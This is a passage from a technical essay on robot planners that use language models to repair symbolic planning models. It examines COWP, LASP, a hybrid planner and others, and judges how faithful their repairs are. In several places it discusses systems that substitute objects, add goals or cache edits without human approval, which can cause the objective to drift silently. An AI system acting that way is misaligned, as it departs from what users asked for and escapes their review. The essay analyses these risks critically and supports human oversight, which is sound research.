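The Closed World planner handled no situations but still completed 44.3% of tasks, presumably because nothing went wrong in many trials. The share of situations handled is therefore a better measure of the repairs than the share of tasks completed, and COWP failed in nearly two-thirds of situations. Many of these failures were unavoidable, because a robot that can only move things around a kitchen cannot fix a power cut or a dry faucet.

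COWP did best when an object was missing and the robot could use something else. It handled around 70% of situations when setting the table, where many of the problems involved missing objects, but only 18% when washing a glass. Much of its advantage therefore came from substitution, which is also the kind of repair most likely to change what satisfies the goal.

The completion rate can be a poor measure of the quality of COWP's repairs. COWP completed 66.0% of water-serving tasks with text-ada-001, the weakest language model tested, and 76.6% with text-davinci-003. Ding and colleagues report that with the weaker model, the system carried on in situations that should have stopped it, and would serve water in a dirty cup. Its completion rate fell by only 10.6 points because the classical planner still did the planning. ProgPrompt, which relied on the language model for the whole plan, fell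 from 69.3% to zero on the same task.

Ding and colleagues recruited six volunteers to judge the plans in these trials, because checking that a plan reached the formal goal would not have been enough. A successful plan had to fulfil the request using actions that the robot could perform and that people would find acceptable. Drinking water from a pan counted as a failure, even though it is physically possible. This standard is stricter than soundness, so the volunteers could reject some repairs that a planner would accept.

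The volunteers' judgments still measure general acceptability. The volunteers were all engineering graduate students between 20 and 40. They had not written the domain models, and they were not judging for a particular user with specific needs. For ordinary errands, their opinions are probably a fair guide to what a designer would accept, because most people agree about everyday items such as pans. They are a much weaker guide when a requirement is specific to one home, such as keeping one person's cup separate because of an allergy.

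The volunteers also judged individual plans, but a faithful repair has to be right about every plan it permits. Serving one guest water in a bowl may be fine, but a rule that bowls count as drinking vessels will also apply to later guests.

### The case for leaving people out

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that other systems handle unforeseen situations by talking to people, but they object that relying on people could reduce a robot's autonomy and limit where it can be used. They also argue that a fixed knowledge base is too narrow because its builders cannot anticipate every situation, whereas a language model can respond to any of them.

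The argument is convincing for most of COWP's queries. COWP may query the language model before every action and again for dozens of objects, and nobody would answer that many questions. But the argument does not rule out asking a person one question at the end, such as whether a bowl would be all right because the cup is dirty. COWP could check every action automatically and consult a person only before it adds a substitute.

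The experiments do not show how much such a question would help. Inner Monologue can normally get extra descriptions of the scene from a person, but Ding and colleagues turned that feature off because their setting excluded people, so its 54.0% score is for a restricted version.

In the demonstration on a real robot, a cup contained a knife, a fork and a spoon, so the robot brought a bowl instead and explained why. The user did learn about the substitution, but only after the robot had made it. A user who objects can refuse the bowl, but the algorithm has no step to remove the rule afterwards.

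### Whether the edits outlast the task

Ding and colleagues do not say whether the next task starts from the edited domain model or the original one. Their algorithm keeps the edits while it works on a task, but has no step for undoing or saving them afterwards. The published scores cover individual trials, so they would not show whether a rule that worked well in one task caused problems in a later one.

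If a robot kept the domain model and received a new problem file for each task, both edits in the water example would persist, but they would take effect under different conditions. The precondition against dirty cups would matter only if the new problem file recorded that a cup was dirty, while the permission to use bowls would apply whenever the file listed a bowl. The safety condition could therefore stop having any effect while the exception it led to still applied.

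The exception could also affect the choice of plan after somebody washes the cup. The cup plan and the bowl plan both have seven steps, so a planner that minimises the number of steps could choose either. COWP's question about the most suitable object would not necessarily help, because COWP asks it in response to a blocked plan and nothing is blocked any more.

Restoring the original model after each task would prevent this, but it would mean asking the same questions again. A condition like the one suggested for the barcode scan would also prevent it, by allowing a bowl only when no clean cup is available, but the rule COWP generates has no such condition.

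### What later systems do differently

COWP's scores date from the time of GPT-3, and current models would presumably answer its questions much better. Even so, adding their answers to the planning model as established facts would still be risky. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with one that treats each addition as a hypothesis to check. They used GPT-4.1 for both and cited COWP as an example of the first. In a simulated home, the classical planner succeeded in 65% of trials when it treated additions as facts and 82% when it checked them. On a real robot, with 15 trials for each method, the figures were 27% and 93%.

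The HUME system attaches to each hypothesis a condition under which the robot can test it. For instance, the robot must be holding a drink to check whether it is sugar-free. The planner includes these checks in its plan and heavily penalizes relying on anything unverified. In one test, the robot picked up a drink from the refrigerator, found that it did not meet the request and went to look on the kitchen island. It kept searching for what the user had asked for because HUME assumes that the task is achievable, whereas COWP would look for a substitute. HUME's checks also concern facts about the world, such as which switch controls a light, but looking at a bowl cannot establish whether the user would accept it as a substitute.

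Another approach makes the change in the goal explicit. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks whose goals and actions use different words. For example, a goal may ask for something "heated" when the robot only has an action called "toast". A language model produces a mapping between the terms, and the system rewrites the goal before checking any plans. EvoPlan solved 98–100% of these mismatched tasks, while a standard classical planner solved 44% on one benchmark and none on the other. A wrong mapping would pass the plan checker, which tests plans only against the rewritten goal, but a person could read the mapping because it is all in one place.

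TAPAS, described in *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (Babu, Schillinger and Asfour, 2025), asks the user for facts it lacks. It divides the work among three language-model agents, which write the domain model, the initial state and the goal. If a user asks for the blue block on top of the red one and the domain model doesn't represent colour, the goal agent requests a new predicate. The initial-state agent then asks the user what colour each block is. The domain agent can also refuse a change, and in tests it correctly rejected requests for unnecessary predicates.

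Its results show that it is hard to make agents ask for missing information. The system adapted successfully in every trial with colours, but in only 70% of trials that required painting robots to finish with enough battery charge. Most of those failures occurred because an agent assumed the starting charge instead of asking. On a separate tyre-changing benchmark, the agents added predicates that made the goals too demanding. These experiments used GPT-4o, and at least some errors of this kind depend on the model. On the standard version of the painting benchmark, GPT-4o solved 57% of problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all of them.

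TAPAS also has a long-term memory, so its changes can outlast a task by design. In one test, the researchers told it to add closing the fridge to the goal of any problem involving a fridge. After they cleared its short-term memory and gave it a similar task, it added the condition that the fridge must not be open. This goal edit persists across tasks, but it is faithful because it follows an explicit instruction. However, TAPAS retrieves memories by text similarity, and Babu and colleagues warn that this can bring up irrelevant ones and produce a flawed or unsolvable problem. If a user asks the robot to leave the fridge open to defrost, for example, the remembered instruction might make the goal contradictory.

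*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with what to keep. Its household robot stores a profile for each user, so a vegetarian who asks for food does not have to mention meat again. The planner has instructions to save lasting preferences and to leave temporary requests in the current conversation. When a user changes or withdraws a preference, the system replaces or removes the stored entry. Under this scheme, agreeing to drink from a bowl because the cup is dirty should count as temporary. A language model still has to make that distinction, and if it saves the answer as a lasting preference, the robot may keep serving drinks in bowls after the cup is clean.

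## LASP: inferring a missing precondition from an execution error

*Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents LASP. When a robot's action has an unexpected result, LASP uses a language model to infer from a description of that result which precondition the domain model lacks. COWP, by contrast, starts from a description of what is wrong, such as a dirty cup. LASP can add preconditions, objects and properties (predicates, or numerical quantities such as temperature), but it assumes that the domain model already lists every effect correctly.

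### Milk on a sandwich

In the main example, a robot has to heat milk and put it on the table. The milk's bottle is not microwave-safe, so the robot must first pour the milk into something else. The pouring action should require a target that can hold liquid, but Chen and colleagues deleted that precondition and left the cup out of the problem file. The planner therefore has the robot put a sandwich on the table and pour the milk onto it. The milk soaks the sandwich and runs onto the table.

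LASP then works as follows:

1. It gives GPT-4 the task, the actions so far, the failed action and a description of the result, and asks for possible causes. Here GPT-4's list began with a misreading of the task and a lack of spatial awareness.
2. It takes the first cause and asks for a precondition that would prevent the error. GPT-4 answers that the target of pouring must be a container.
3. It asks whether the model's existing properties can express this. GPT-4 says no, so LASP creates a new property, "is-container", and adds it to the pouring action.
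4. It runs the planner again. There is still no plan, because no object in the problem file is both a container and safe to microwave. LASP shows GPT-4 a list of other objects in the kitchen (a cup, a plate and a knife) and adds the one it picks, the cup.
5. The robot carries out the new plan. If it reaches the goal, LASP stops. If the same error returns, LASP drops the edit and tries the next cause. If a different error appears, LASP keeps the edit and starts again on the new error.

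Without its effects, the edited action looks like this:

```
(:action pour-liquid
   :parameters   (?r - robot ?liq - liquid ?obj1 ?obj2 - object
                  ?loc - location)
   :precondition (and (holding ?r ?obj1) (liquid-in ?liq ?obj1)
                      (on ?obj2 ?loc)
                      (is-container ?obj2)))     ; added by LASP
```

A new property also needs values, since under the closed-world assumption nothing is a container until the initial state lists it as one. LASP finds the property closest in meaning among those that have values in the environment but are missing from the planning model, and copies its values. In the milk example that property is "can-contain-liquid", which is a very good match. A wicker basket would therefore not count as a container here, although it is one in ordinary English.

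A bad match can be hard to see. Chen and colleagues also ran COWP on a task in which the microwave door had to be closed, and gave it the true cause of the error. COWP generated a sensible predicate, "microwave_is_open", but matched it to "is_microwave" instead of "is_open", so the new fact got the wrong value and every run failed. The mistake is in the copied values, so someone reading the repaired action would see a reasonable condition about the door. Even a good match copies only the initial values. That is enough for a lasting property such as being able to hold liquid, but if the property can change, the actions that change the original will not update the copy.

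### When the explanation and the edit disagree

Chen and colleagues include records of a successful and an unsuccessful repair. In the successful one, the robot drops a sandwich that is too hot to hold. GPT-4 first suggests that the gripper is faulty or cannot withstand heat, and it proposes that the gripper must be heat-resistant and in good working order. The domain model has no property for the gripper's state, but it has the object's temperature and the temperature the robot can tolerate. GPT-4 picks these two, and the resulting precondition correctly requires that the object be no hotter than the robot can tolerate.

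In the unsuccessful repair, GPT-4 responds to another spilled-milk error by correctly proposing, in English, that the target must be a container. It then wrongly decides that the existing property "is-open" can express this, so the precondition becomes that the target must be open. A person who reviewed only the English would probably reject the successful repair and approve this one.

The records also show that LASP cannot conclude that the model is correct. GPT-4's suggested causes include faulty sensors and trouble handling the bottle, and LASP turns even these into preconditions. If a robot with a complete model dropped a bottle by chance, LASP would still try to edit the model.

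### Why one failure does not determine the repair

A failed action shows that at least one of its true preconditions was false, but not which one. Suppose an action a has true preconditions pre(a), and the robot tries it in state s. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, write the two possible lessons as

failure:  pre(a) ⊈ s

success:  pre(a) ⊆ s

Suppose six facts were false when the robot poured milk onto the sandwich. The target was not a container, was not rigid and had no handle. The robot was not wearing its glove, the fridge was not closed and the microwave was not open. Any one of the six could be the missing precondition, or several could be missing at once. This gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 candidate repairs, six of which add a single precondition, and all 63 explain the failure equally well. Facts that were true at the time might also be missing preconditions,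 but this failure provides no evidence about them.

When an action succeeds, any candidate precondition that was false at the time can't be necessary. In LASP's final plan, the robot pours the milk into the cup while the fridge is open, the microwave is closed and the glove is off. Pouring therefore doesn't require the fridge to be closed, the microwave to be open or the glove to be on. If the cup is rigid and has a handle, three candidates remain. The table continues the example with further pours.

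| What happens | Candidates not ruled out | Combinations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring onto the sandwich fails | all six | 63 |
| Pouring into the cup succeeds | container, rigid, handle | 7 |
| Pouring into a bowl without a handle succeeds | container, rigid | 3 |
| Pouring onto a flat plate fails | container, rigid | 2 |
| Pouring into a soft pouch succeeds | container | 1 |

LASP stops at the second row because the robot has reached the goal. "Is-container" is the right choice among the seven remaining combinations, but the reason to prefer it over "has a handle" comes from GPT-4's general knowledge about milk, not from the robot's experience.

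Aineto and Scala keep every remaining explanation instead of choosing one. They use these to build a cautious model, which requires every precondition not yet ruled out, and a permissive model, which allows an action whenever at least one remaining explanation does. After the cup, the cautious model would allow only rigid containers with handles. Its plans always work, but it excludes some other plans that would work too. The permissive model has a plan whenever the true model has one, but that plan may fail. LASP's single guess has neither guarantee.

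The cautious and permissive models converge on the true model given enough examples. The proof assumes accurate observations and a fixed list of possible facts, but a language model that can invent properties keeps adding to that list.

Failures are still necessary, because successes alone never establish that an action requires anything. *STRIPS-WM* (2026), which learns planning models from images, tested learning without negative examples. In two versions of a dinner-table domain, the learned models allowed 6,864 and 6,893 state-action combinations that were absent from the data, and planning became much worse. The system's negative examples are partly guesses, because they are actions missing from the recorded data, and an unrecorded action may still be physically possible.

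### Nine damaged models

Chen and colleagues tested LASP on four kitchen tasks. They made nine damaged versions of the planning models, deleting one crucial precondition from each of seven versions and two from each of the others, and ran LASP five times on each version.

| Task | Deleted precondition | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Serve fruit | the object is light enough to lift | 100% |
| Store fruit | the fridge is open | 100% |
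| Heat sandwich | the object is not too hot to pick up | 100% |
| Heat sandwich | the microwave is closed | 100% |
| Heat sandwich | both of the above | 100% |
| Heat milk | the target can contain liquid | 80% |
| Heat milk | the robot's hand is empty before it puts on the glove | 100% |
| Heat milk | the object is not too hot to pick up | 100% |
| Heat milk | the target can contain liquid, and the object is not too hot | 60% |

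LASP succeeded in 42 of the 45 runs. Its average success rate was 100% for serving fruit, storing fruit and heating a sandwich, and 85% for heating milk. All three failures happened because GPT-4 wrongly decided that an existing property could express "container", as in the failure described above. Five runs per case is a small sample, since a system with a true success rate of 55% would succeed in all five about 5% of the time.

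LASP did much better than systems in which GPT-4 wrote the whole plan. The best of these, Inner Monologue, completed 20% of runs on each heating task. But those tasks take at least 10 and 13 steps, and LASP used a classical planner to find the steps, so the gap does not measure the quality of its repairs. COWP is a fairer comparison because it also uses a classical planner. On four of the cases with one deleted precondition, COWP received the same kind of error descriptions as LASP. It succeeded in 40% of runs on three cases and none on the fourth, while LASP succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs on those cases.

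The test was easier than a real kitchen. An oracle, meaning a hidden reference model with all the preconditions, decided whether each action worked. When it rejected an action, GPT-4 described the accident, following instructions that included the conditions the action had failed to meet. GPT-4 had therefore been given the answer when it wrote the clue. A camera image of spilled milk would contain much more irrelevant detail. The environment also supplied the true value of any property on request, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

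With the oracle, Chen and colleagues could easily have checked whether each repair was faithful by comparing the added precondition with the one they had deleted, but they scored only whether the robot completed its task. Some of the 42 successful runs may therefore have ended with a wrong precondition that happened to produce a working plan.

In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) did score the knowledge itself. Their agent, XENON, plays a game in which players make items out of other items. It starts with a language model's guesses about what each item requires. The researchers counted the items whose learned requirements exactly matched the game's.

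XENON also waits longer before revising its model. It changes an item's requirements only after mining, crafting and smelting have each failed repeatedly, since the agent may have chosen the wrong action or carried it out badly. Once the agent obtains an item, XENON replaces its guess with the ingredients actually used up. Requirements are harder to confirm this way in a kitchen, because a cup's handle isn't used up, so filling the cup with milk doesn't show whether the handle was needed.

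### What a spurious precondition can do

If LASP had chosen "has a handle" instead of "is a container", the robot would have poured the milk into the cup and reached the goal, and LASP would have accepted the repair.

The robot might later pour milk into a basket with a handle, and the visible mess would trigger another repair. But the robot would also stop pouring milk into bowls, which would produce no error. Only a successful pour into something without a handle could show that the precondition is wrong, and the planner no longer proposes such pours. LASP also has no step for removing a precondition after the robot has reached its goal.

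An added precondition is a restricting edit, so it cannot create a shortcut by itself, but it can still lead to a plan that nobody wants. For example, if the only microwave-safe object with a handle is a jug the owner uses for plant fertiliser, the robot will heat the milk in that jug instead of in one of the clean bowls in the cupboard.

A spurious precondition can also lead to a loosening edit. If it leaves the planner without a plan, LASP adds an object, which makes new plans possible. GPT-4 chooses the object based on the task, the failed action and the unmet precondition, but it is not told why the object was missing from the problem file. In the experiments, the researchers had removed the objects that the repaired plans needed, so adding one back was the right response. In a home, though, the owner may have left a vase out of the file on purpose.

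It is unclear how long these edits last. Chen and colleagues say that LASP's knowledge base grows with experience and that LASP avoids repeating errors it has corrected, but their published algorithm returns only the final plan, not the repaired model.

Other systems of the period also stopped at the first success. In *Language Models can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (2024), a language model predicts both the preconditions and the effects of actions, and the learning loop ends when a plan reaches the goal. Stopping there is riskier than in LASP, because a wrongly added effect can allow new plans.

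### Testing a repair before relying on it

More recent language models still tend to treat guesses as facts. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, gave three models statistics about an unseen floor plan, for example that one room is west of another 83% of the time. When the models wrote assumed connections into a PDDL problem file, they treated these statistics almost as certainties and revised an assumption only after the simulator rejected an action. Methods that used the statistics needed around 40% fewer calls to the language model than methods that relied only on observations, but the statistics were always accurate, so the experiment did not test what happens when they are misleading.

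Xiao and colleagues, whose HUME system checks its guesses, put LASP in the same group as COWP. They warn that systems without such checks can fail silently, because a plan may finish even though it relies on a false fact. In one demonstration, HUME had to set a microwave to 40 seconds and guessed that a button added 10 seconds. When it pressed the button and the display went up by 5, it corrected the model. This repair is easy to check because the display shows the right value as well as the error. HUME's hypotheses cover objects, attributes and effects, but not preconditions. Checking whether a precondition is necessary requires trying the action without it, which could spill more milk in LASP's example.

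Such trials are easier to run in a simulator. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes ReSYNC, which uses one to distinguish between competing explanations. In one task, a robot cannot pick up a hammer because it is in a closed drawer. The robot learns by trial and error to pull the drawer open, and then has to learn a predicate that explains why this helped. "The drawer is open" and "the hammer is in an open drawer" both fit its experience, so it generates more situations in the simulator where only one is true, such as an open drawer without the hammer.

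ReSYNC solved 70% of new combinations of problems on average. A version without the extra situations, trained on the same number of examples, did 10–36% worse in the first stage of training. The method needs people to design a series of training tasks that provoke useful failures, and it assumes the robot can tell when it has failed and which object was responsible.

Li and colleagues also found a problem they call semantic drift. ReSYNC's predicates are neural networks that classify facts as true or false, and a new skill can put the robot in situations that the old networks misclassify. For example, pushing a block aside may nudge a drawer and make "is open" inaccurate. In a block-stacking domain, retraining the old predicates after each new skill gave 67% success on training tasks and 84% on new ones, compared with 28% and 47% without retraining. The predicate keeps its name and its place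 in every precondition while the situations it applies to change, which also changes any goal that includes it.

EMPIRIC, a system by Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), chooses its own experiments. A coding agent starts with a physics simulator that leaves out some mechanism, such as glue or wind, and writes code to add it. To test a revision, it replays its recorded actions in the new simulator and compares the predictions with what happened. This would catch an edit that explains the latest failure but contradicts an earlier success. LASP could run a similar check on its preconditions, since a fact that was false when an action succeeded cannot be necessary for that action.

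To rank possible experiments, EMPIRIC draws K samples of the quantities it is unsure about, such as how long the glue takes to set. For each sample i, it calculates the probability rᵢ that a yes-or-no test will come out as yes. The expected information from the experiment is

I = H((1/K) Σ rᵢ) − (1/K) Σ H(rᵢ)

where H is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome, which is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. EMPIRIC uses the formula for numerical quantities, but it also works for the milk. Suppose half the samples say that the target must be a container and half say that it must have a handle. Both predict that pouring into the cup will succeed, so I = H(1) − 0 = 0 bits. They disagree about a bowl without a handle, so I = H(0.5) − 0 = 1 bit. LASP's successful pour could not have distinguished the two explanations, while pouring into the bowl would have settled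 the matter.

EMPIRIC completed every run in five simulated domains. One of its tasks was to topple a target domino, which the robot could have done by pushing it directly. Liang and colleagues wanted it to fall in a chain reaction started from a particular domino, so they wrote a test that examines the whole sequence of events and rejects any other method. The robot could learn how dominoes fall from experiments, but the researchers had to supply the rule about which one to push.

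## A hybrid planner that adds tidying steps and stores its repairs

COWP and LASP edit a model only when something has gone wrong or is about to. A hybrid planner for robots, published in November 2025, also has a language model review plans that already work. This review could catch the robot that leaves the medicine on the river bank, even though that plan never produces an error. It also lets the language model change a plan that had no faults.

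The classical planner runs first. If it finds a plan, the language model looks for anything that common sense would add to it. If the planner finds no plan, the language model looks for gaps in the domain model, and the system translates its suggestions into formal preconditions, actions or subgoals. The system stores its fixes for later use, and no person approves them.

### A missing action and an open fridge

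In the first household demonstration, the developers deleted an action that a microwave task needed, so the planner could not find a plan. The language model proposed the missing action, and the planner could then solve the task. This loosening edit repairs a fact about how the microwave works, so anyone can check it by comparing the new action with the deleted one or trying it in the kitchen. Finding a plan is a weaker check, because the task would also become solvable if the restored action lacked one of its preconditions, such as a closed door.

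In the second demonstration, a robot has to fetch a beer from the fridge. The classical planner returns a seven-step plan that meets the goal but leaves the fridge open. The language model adds an eighth step to close it. The domain model already represented the open door correctly, and the goal didn't mention it, so the extra step adds a preference about how the kitchen should be left.

The developers suggest two ways to write this view into the planning model. The first is a soft goal, a fact that earns a reward if it is true at the end but that the plan may ignore. A later version of PDDL than the 1998 one allows something like this:

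```
(:goal (and (has-beer user)
            (preference tidy (closed fridge))))
(:metric minimize (+ (total-cost) (* 2 (is-violated tidy))))
```

The second is a conditional rule that requires closing the fridge whenever the plan takes out a beer and does not use the fridge again. Both edit the goal, but only the second, which is compulsory, rules out the seven-step plan.

With a soft goal, everything depends on the size of the reward. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, define the utility of a plan π as

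u(π) = (sum of the rewards for the soft goals it achieves) − cost(π)

If every step costs 1 and a closed fridge adds r to the utility, the seven-step plan has utility −7 and the eight-step plan has r − 8. The planner closes the fridge only if r is greater than 1. Keyder and Geffner show that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can handle such goals after a simple translation. Once the beer has arrived, the plan must end with one of two bookkeeping actions. One costs 0 but requires a closed fridge, and the other works with an open fridge and costs r.

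A soft goal can also change how the robot meets the main goal. Suppose the robot has only one hand, so it must put the beer down to close the door and then pick it up again. Fetching a cold beer and closing the door now takes ten steps, while fetching a warm beer from the pantry takes nine. If r is less than 2, the robot brings a cold beer and leaves the fridge open. If r is more than 2, it brings a warm beer, because it can do that without opening the fridge. No value of r makes it fetch a cold beer and close the door, which is probably what the user wanted.

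The developers compared planning with and without the soft goal in what they call a sketch of an ablation. The planners chose the eight-step plan, and the developers conclude that the method preserves optimality. It does so only for the new objective, since the seven-step plan is still the shortest way to do what the user asked. The developers also report that plan length and running time stayed within 5% of the seven-step baseline, but an eighth step makes the plan about 14% longer.

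### Whether closing the fridge was part of the request

Most people who ask for a beer would expect the robot to close the fridge without being told. If the user would reject a plan that leaves the door open, the language model's edit brings the chosen plan closer to the user's intent. But the user might be putting away the shopping and want the door left open.

Planning researchers dealt with this kind of tidying long before language models. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, let people declare "restore" constraints, such as that drawers should be closed. If a declared condition C holds in the initial state w₀, it must hold again in the final state wₙ, unless the goal G contradicts it:

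w₀ ⊨ C  ⟹  (wₙ ⊨ C or G ⊨ ¬C)

The planner first finds a plan for the goal. It then checks which constraints the plan's actions have broken, adds clean-up goals for those, and gives up on any it cannot achieve. Direct orders therefore take priority over tidiness. Planning in two phases can miss a good solution, because the planner may pick an action whose mess it cannot clean up even when another action would have made no mess.

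Under this definition, the robot must close the fridge after getting the beer only if it was closed when the user asked. A language model applying the general rule that fridges should be closed would close it either way. Weld and Etzioni considered having agents clean up after other people too, but warned that an agent might start tidying while someone was still working.

Giving the initial state this role makes sense because, as Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A robot can therefore infer some unstated preferences from what it finds. For example, a closed fridge is evidence that the household wants it closed. Their algorithm inferred both side effects to avoid and preferences about how to organise an environment from such evidence, though only in simple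 test environments.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs no declared constraints. It counts every change that is not part of the goal as a side effect and uses soft goals to find a plan with as few as possible. In one floor-painting problem, this reduced side effects from five to one but increased planning time from 0.4 to 11.6 seconds. The method would close the fridge without consulting a language model, provided the domain model has a predicate for open doors. On its own, however, it does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so wiping a worktop would count against a plan as much as leaving the fridge open. Klassen and colleagues note that whether a side effect is negative depends on the people it affects. A screwdriver left in a robot's hand is convenient for the robot but a nuisance for anyone else who needs it.

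As a rough rule, an extra step is probably part of what the user meant if it undoes a change that the robot itself made and the request did not call for. If the step instead improves on the state the robot found, such as throwing out old food while the fridge is open, the language model is more likely to be adding a goal that the user did not intend, and the robot should ask first. The step added in the beer demonstration is of the first kind if the fridge started out closed. However, the planner's commonsense review does not distinguish between the two kinds, so it could add either.

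A household also can't count on the review to notice the norms it cares about. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) 550 simulated scenes in which a robot could reach its goal with or without breaking a social norm. With no hint about norms, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. They never returned a shared object to its place or washed a used dish. Compliance rose to 43.9% when the researchers named a broad category of norms, and to 63.8% when they stated the exact rule. The hybrid planner's request for a commonsense review is also a kind of hint, so its language model would presumably do better than 24.7%, but it could still close the fridge and leave the dirty glass unwashed.

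Stating the rules in advance looks more dependable. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave simulated household robots the customs of a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year. They then reversed some of the rules, for instance by having children served before elders, and tested seven frontier models on 11 episodes. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original rules, it also passed under the reversed ones. The test covers only one family's customs, but it shows that current models will follow an explicit house rule even when it contradicts the usual practice. The owner can also read and correct a written list of house rules, which isn't possible with an unstated norm inside a language model.

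### What the cache keeps

The hybrid planner stores its fixes in a cache and reuses them without human approval. The published algorithm caches the language model's rewritten plan without checking its validity again, so the stored plan may be invalid even though the original came from a sound planner. For example, if closing the door requires an empty hand and the robot is still holding the beer, the stored plan will fail every time the system retrieves it.

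A plan checker such as VAL could easily catch this mistake, but it would not flag an unwanted step that works. A stored plan can therefore be harder to review than an edited model. The goal and domain model may look exactly as the designer left them, and the change appears only in the list of actions.

However, the system reuses a cached fix only when it gets the same goal in the same initial state, which greatly limits the damage. If the beer is in another room, the planner starts again. A bad plan in this cache affects only repetitions of one task, whereas in the hospital example, the rule that a scan counts as verification applied to every later delivery. The evidence for silent objective drift in this system is therefore weak, even though the system meets both conditions for it by storing changes without human approval.

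The narrow key also limits reuse. A microwave action restored for one meal can't be reused for the next if the starting state is different, so the language model has to work it out again and may give it different preconditions. Developers who want to reuse fixes more often will be tempted to match similar tasks as well as identical ones. Each stored fix would then apply to more situations that nobody considered when the system created it.

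Even exact matching can retrieve an outdated plan if the key omits something important. If the owner tells the robot to stop closing the fridge and nobody records this in the state or the goal, the old plan still matches. Showing the owner each new entry before its first reuse would help with this. The old plan also still matches after a designer corrects the domain model, since a key made of only the initial state and the goal stays the same. Adding the domain model's version number to the key would solve this problem.

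### What the demonstrations support

The developers claim that their system produces more valid plans and succeeds at more tasks than a planner without the language model. The demonstrations do not establish this, because measuring a success rate requires many tasks and repeated trials. In the microwave task, the classical planner failed because the developers had removed an action it needed. In the beer task, the same planner achieved the goal it was given.

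A third demonstration starts with a camera image and ends with a simulated robot arm handling coloured cubes. A language model did the planning instead of the classical planner, so the result provides little evidence about repair.

The fourth is a puzzle in which a robot must find the cube with a hidden black dot and move it to another platform. On this one problem, the language model produced a seven-step plan in 1.12 seconds. Several versions of A\*, a standard search algorithm, found plans of the same length but took 50 to 55 seconds, and some other search methods failed or ran out of time.

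The planning model was correct but slow to search, so the developers then added five preconditions that a language model had proposed. They report that this made the classical search faster, but they give no figures. Among other things, these preconditions forbid putting the wrong cube on the target platform. That is harmless in this puzzle, but if a later task required both cubes on that platform, the planner would find no plan.

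### FixMyPlan

*FixMyPlan* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2025) proposes a similar review of successful plans, but uses it to edit the domain model. Its example comes from Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a robot arm stacks blocks. The action for lifting a block off another normally deletes the fact "arm-empty". If the model omits this effect, the arm still counts as empty and can pick up a second block while holding the first. The planner then finds a plan that a one-handed robot could not carry out.

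FixMyPlan works in four stages, all using a language model:

1. It translates the plan into English, with the preconditions and effects of each step.
2. It judges whether each step makes sense given the ones before.
3. If the plan fails, it compares the domain model with the written description of the task and suggests corrections.
4. It rewrites the domain model in PDDL, and the planner tries again.

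If the new model has no plan, the system returns to the original so that errors do not build up. If it has one, the review repeats, up to a fixed number of rounds. This rule protects against repairs that are too strict, but only the language model's judgment guards against an edit that loosens the model and opens a shortcut. Language models are not very reliable critics of plans, and no person takes part in any stage. An earlier draft of *FixMyPlan* lists minimising human intervention as an aim, although both versions suggest expert feedback as future work.

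Mistakes would also spread further in FixMyPlan than in the hybrid planner. If FixMyPlan's judge decided that a sensible robot always closes the fridge, the correction would go into the domain model and apply to every task that used it.

The planned experiments would test this fairly well. Tantakoun and colleagues intend to damage five domains by adding or removing preconditions and effects, keeping only versions that still produce a plan. Two of the domains use meaningless names, which would show how much the judge depends on the English words. But they report no results. A later paper by Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, tests a different task, writing new domain models from English descriptions.

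## Choosing the most reasonable of several repairs that all work

A repair system that stops at the first edit to produce a working plan may miss many others that would also work. Caglar and colleagues (AAAI 2024) give the example of a traveller who wants to get from city A to city C when no bus or taxi route connects them. They list 20 repairs, each of which adds one fact to the initial state and lets the planner find a plan. Two start a bus or taxi service between the neighbouring cities B and C. Sixteen start services between cities that are not neighbours. The other two make the traveller start in both A and another city at once.

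The problem file records which cities are neighbours, but no action uses that information, so it makes no difference to the planner. Counting edits doesn't help choose among the 20 repairs either, because each makes exactly one. Bercher and colleagues report that most repair methods minimise this count, and they describe the choice among working repairs as important but under-studied.

Caglar and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of language models editing planning models and asked whether a language model could make this choice. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their scores are outdated, but their definitions are still useful.

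### Excuses

Researchers studied how to choose among repairs that all work long before language models. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) describe a household robot that, when no plan can achieve its task, offers an "excuse", a change to the initial state that would make a plan possible. If someone tells the robot to tidy the kitchen table and the kitchen door is locked, it can reply that it could do so if the door were unlocked.

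They set four conditions for the best excuse:

- It may not change anything that could bring about the goal directly.
- It may not include unnecessary changes.
- It should go back to the underlying cause. If the robot could unlock the door itself with the right key, the missing key is a better excuse than the locked door.
- If several excuses remain, the best is the one with the lowest cost, according to costs that someone has assigned to each change.

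In the hospital example, the robot could not use "the medicine is already verified" as an excuse, because that is part of the goal. It would instead report that the nurse is off duty, and someone could then call a nurse.

These conditions also rule out both repairs that put the traveller in two cities, because her location is part of the goal. The 18 new bus and taxi services all pass every condition before the last. For that one, somebody would have to think of making services between neighbouring cities cheaper. Caglar and colleagues wanted a language model to make this kind of judgment instead.

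### Soundness and likelihood

They judge an edited model by its soundness and by its likelihood, which they define as

P(M₂ = M′ | M₁ = M, U₁ = U)

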